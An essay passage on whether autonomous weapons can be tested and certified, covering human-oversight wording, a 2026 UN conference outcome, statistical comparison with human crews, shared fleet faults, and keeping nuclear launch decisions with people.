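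British policy uses different words for the human role. Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules for dependable AI, requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove. A related policy document refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement that suits the context. In September 2025, 42 countries also called for meaningful human control in a joint statement at the United Nations.

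None of these phrases is a testable requirement by itself. If an operator supervises 20 drones and each needs a decision every five minutes, the operator has 15 seconds per decision. Whether this is meaningful control depends on what the operator can see and do in that time. Testers can find out by inserting wrong targets into a trial and counting how many the operator rejects.

### The November 2026 UN conference

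Countries discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which makes decisions by consensus. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban, but the United States does not support one.

Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a clear majority at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Early on 21 November, delegates agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks this gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from those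 two countries. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding. Certifiers will therefore have to keep working with national policies and the existing law of war.

### Can testing make such weapons acceptable?

The American government has argued since 2018 that automating target identification and engagement can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. A machine does not get tired or frightened, and an uncrewed vehicle can wait for a better view without endangering a crew. Such a weapon should be compared with the people who would otherwise make the decision, who also make mistakes.

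This comparison is easier to test than an absolute limit. If trained crews mistake 1 civilian vehicle in 100 for a target under certain conditions, about 300 trials without an error would show with 95 per cent confidence that a machine does better under those conditions. Testers should show the crews and the machine the same scenes, including decoys, and let the crews use the information they would have in combat.

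The comparison can still make the machine look safer than it is. Different crews tend to make different mistakes, but 500 drones with the same network share every design fault. If the enemy finds a disguise that makes buses look like missile launchers to the network, all 500 may attack buses on the same afternoon. The average error rate in past trials would not predict this. Supporters of autonomous weapons therefore need to show how quickly commanders could detect a shared fault and stop the whole fleet, as well as how rarely a single drone errs.

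Others hold that nobody can certify these weapons for open settings such as a city, where civilians and fighters mix and the enemy adapts. The evidence supports this for present methods. No complete specification of a lawful target exists, testing would require an enormous number of trials, and each time the network is retrained, earlier trials become weaker evidence. Better sensors and simulation could make testing more practical, but they would not make proportionality measurable. Many advocates of a ban also object that no one may be properly accountable when a machine kills the wrong person, a problem that even a perfect test record would not resolve.

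A middle position would allow narrow uses against materiel. For example, a ship far from land could automatically engage anything that flies towards it just above the waves at twice the speed of sound. Engineers can write that rule in metres and seconds, and no airliner flies that way. Breaking off an engagement is still dangerous for the crew, but false alarms should be rare because so few harmless objects match the rule.

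The case for certification is strongest for weapons that attack only materiel, but that restriction itself adds little, because from above an ammunition lorry may look exactly like a lorry full of food. Certifiers should ask whether the target has a measurable property that protected objects lack, whether few protected objects are present, and whether the enemy could easily give that property to something harmless. A supersonic missile near a warship passes all three tests. A tank in a remote desert may pass them if the developers have good evidence about decoys, while a person holding a rifle fails the first.

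### Keeping nuclear launch decisions with people

The Senate committee's bill would ban the use of AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Liang. Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023. The Senate bill would not prohibit using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

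The strongest technical reason for a ban is that real nuclear attacks are rare. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once in a million hours, or about every 114 years, and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. In 1,000 years there would be about nine false alarms and one real attack, so about nine in ten automatic launches would be mistakes. Nobody could confirm even that false-alarm rate by testing the system in service, and there are no recordings of real attacks to train it on.

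In September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite registered sunlight on clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, knowledge that was not in the warning system.

The main argument for automating retaliation is that an enemy might destroy a country's leaders before they could respond, and that guaranteed retaliation would deter such an attack. A country can get much of the same deterrence from submarines that would survive the attack, with officers who could still act hours later. Waiting is dangerous if the alarm is real, but a mistaken launch could start the war that automation is meant to prevent.

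A ban on automatic launch would still let AI influence the decision through the information on the president's screen. If a network has labelled the objects as missiles, a person with ten minutes to decide may accept the label without questioning it. To give the person a real chance of catching a mistake, designers would need to supply evidence from a separate source, such as ground radar interpreted without that network.
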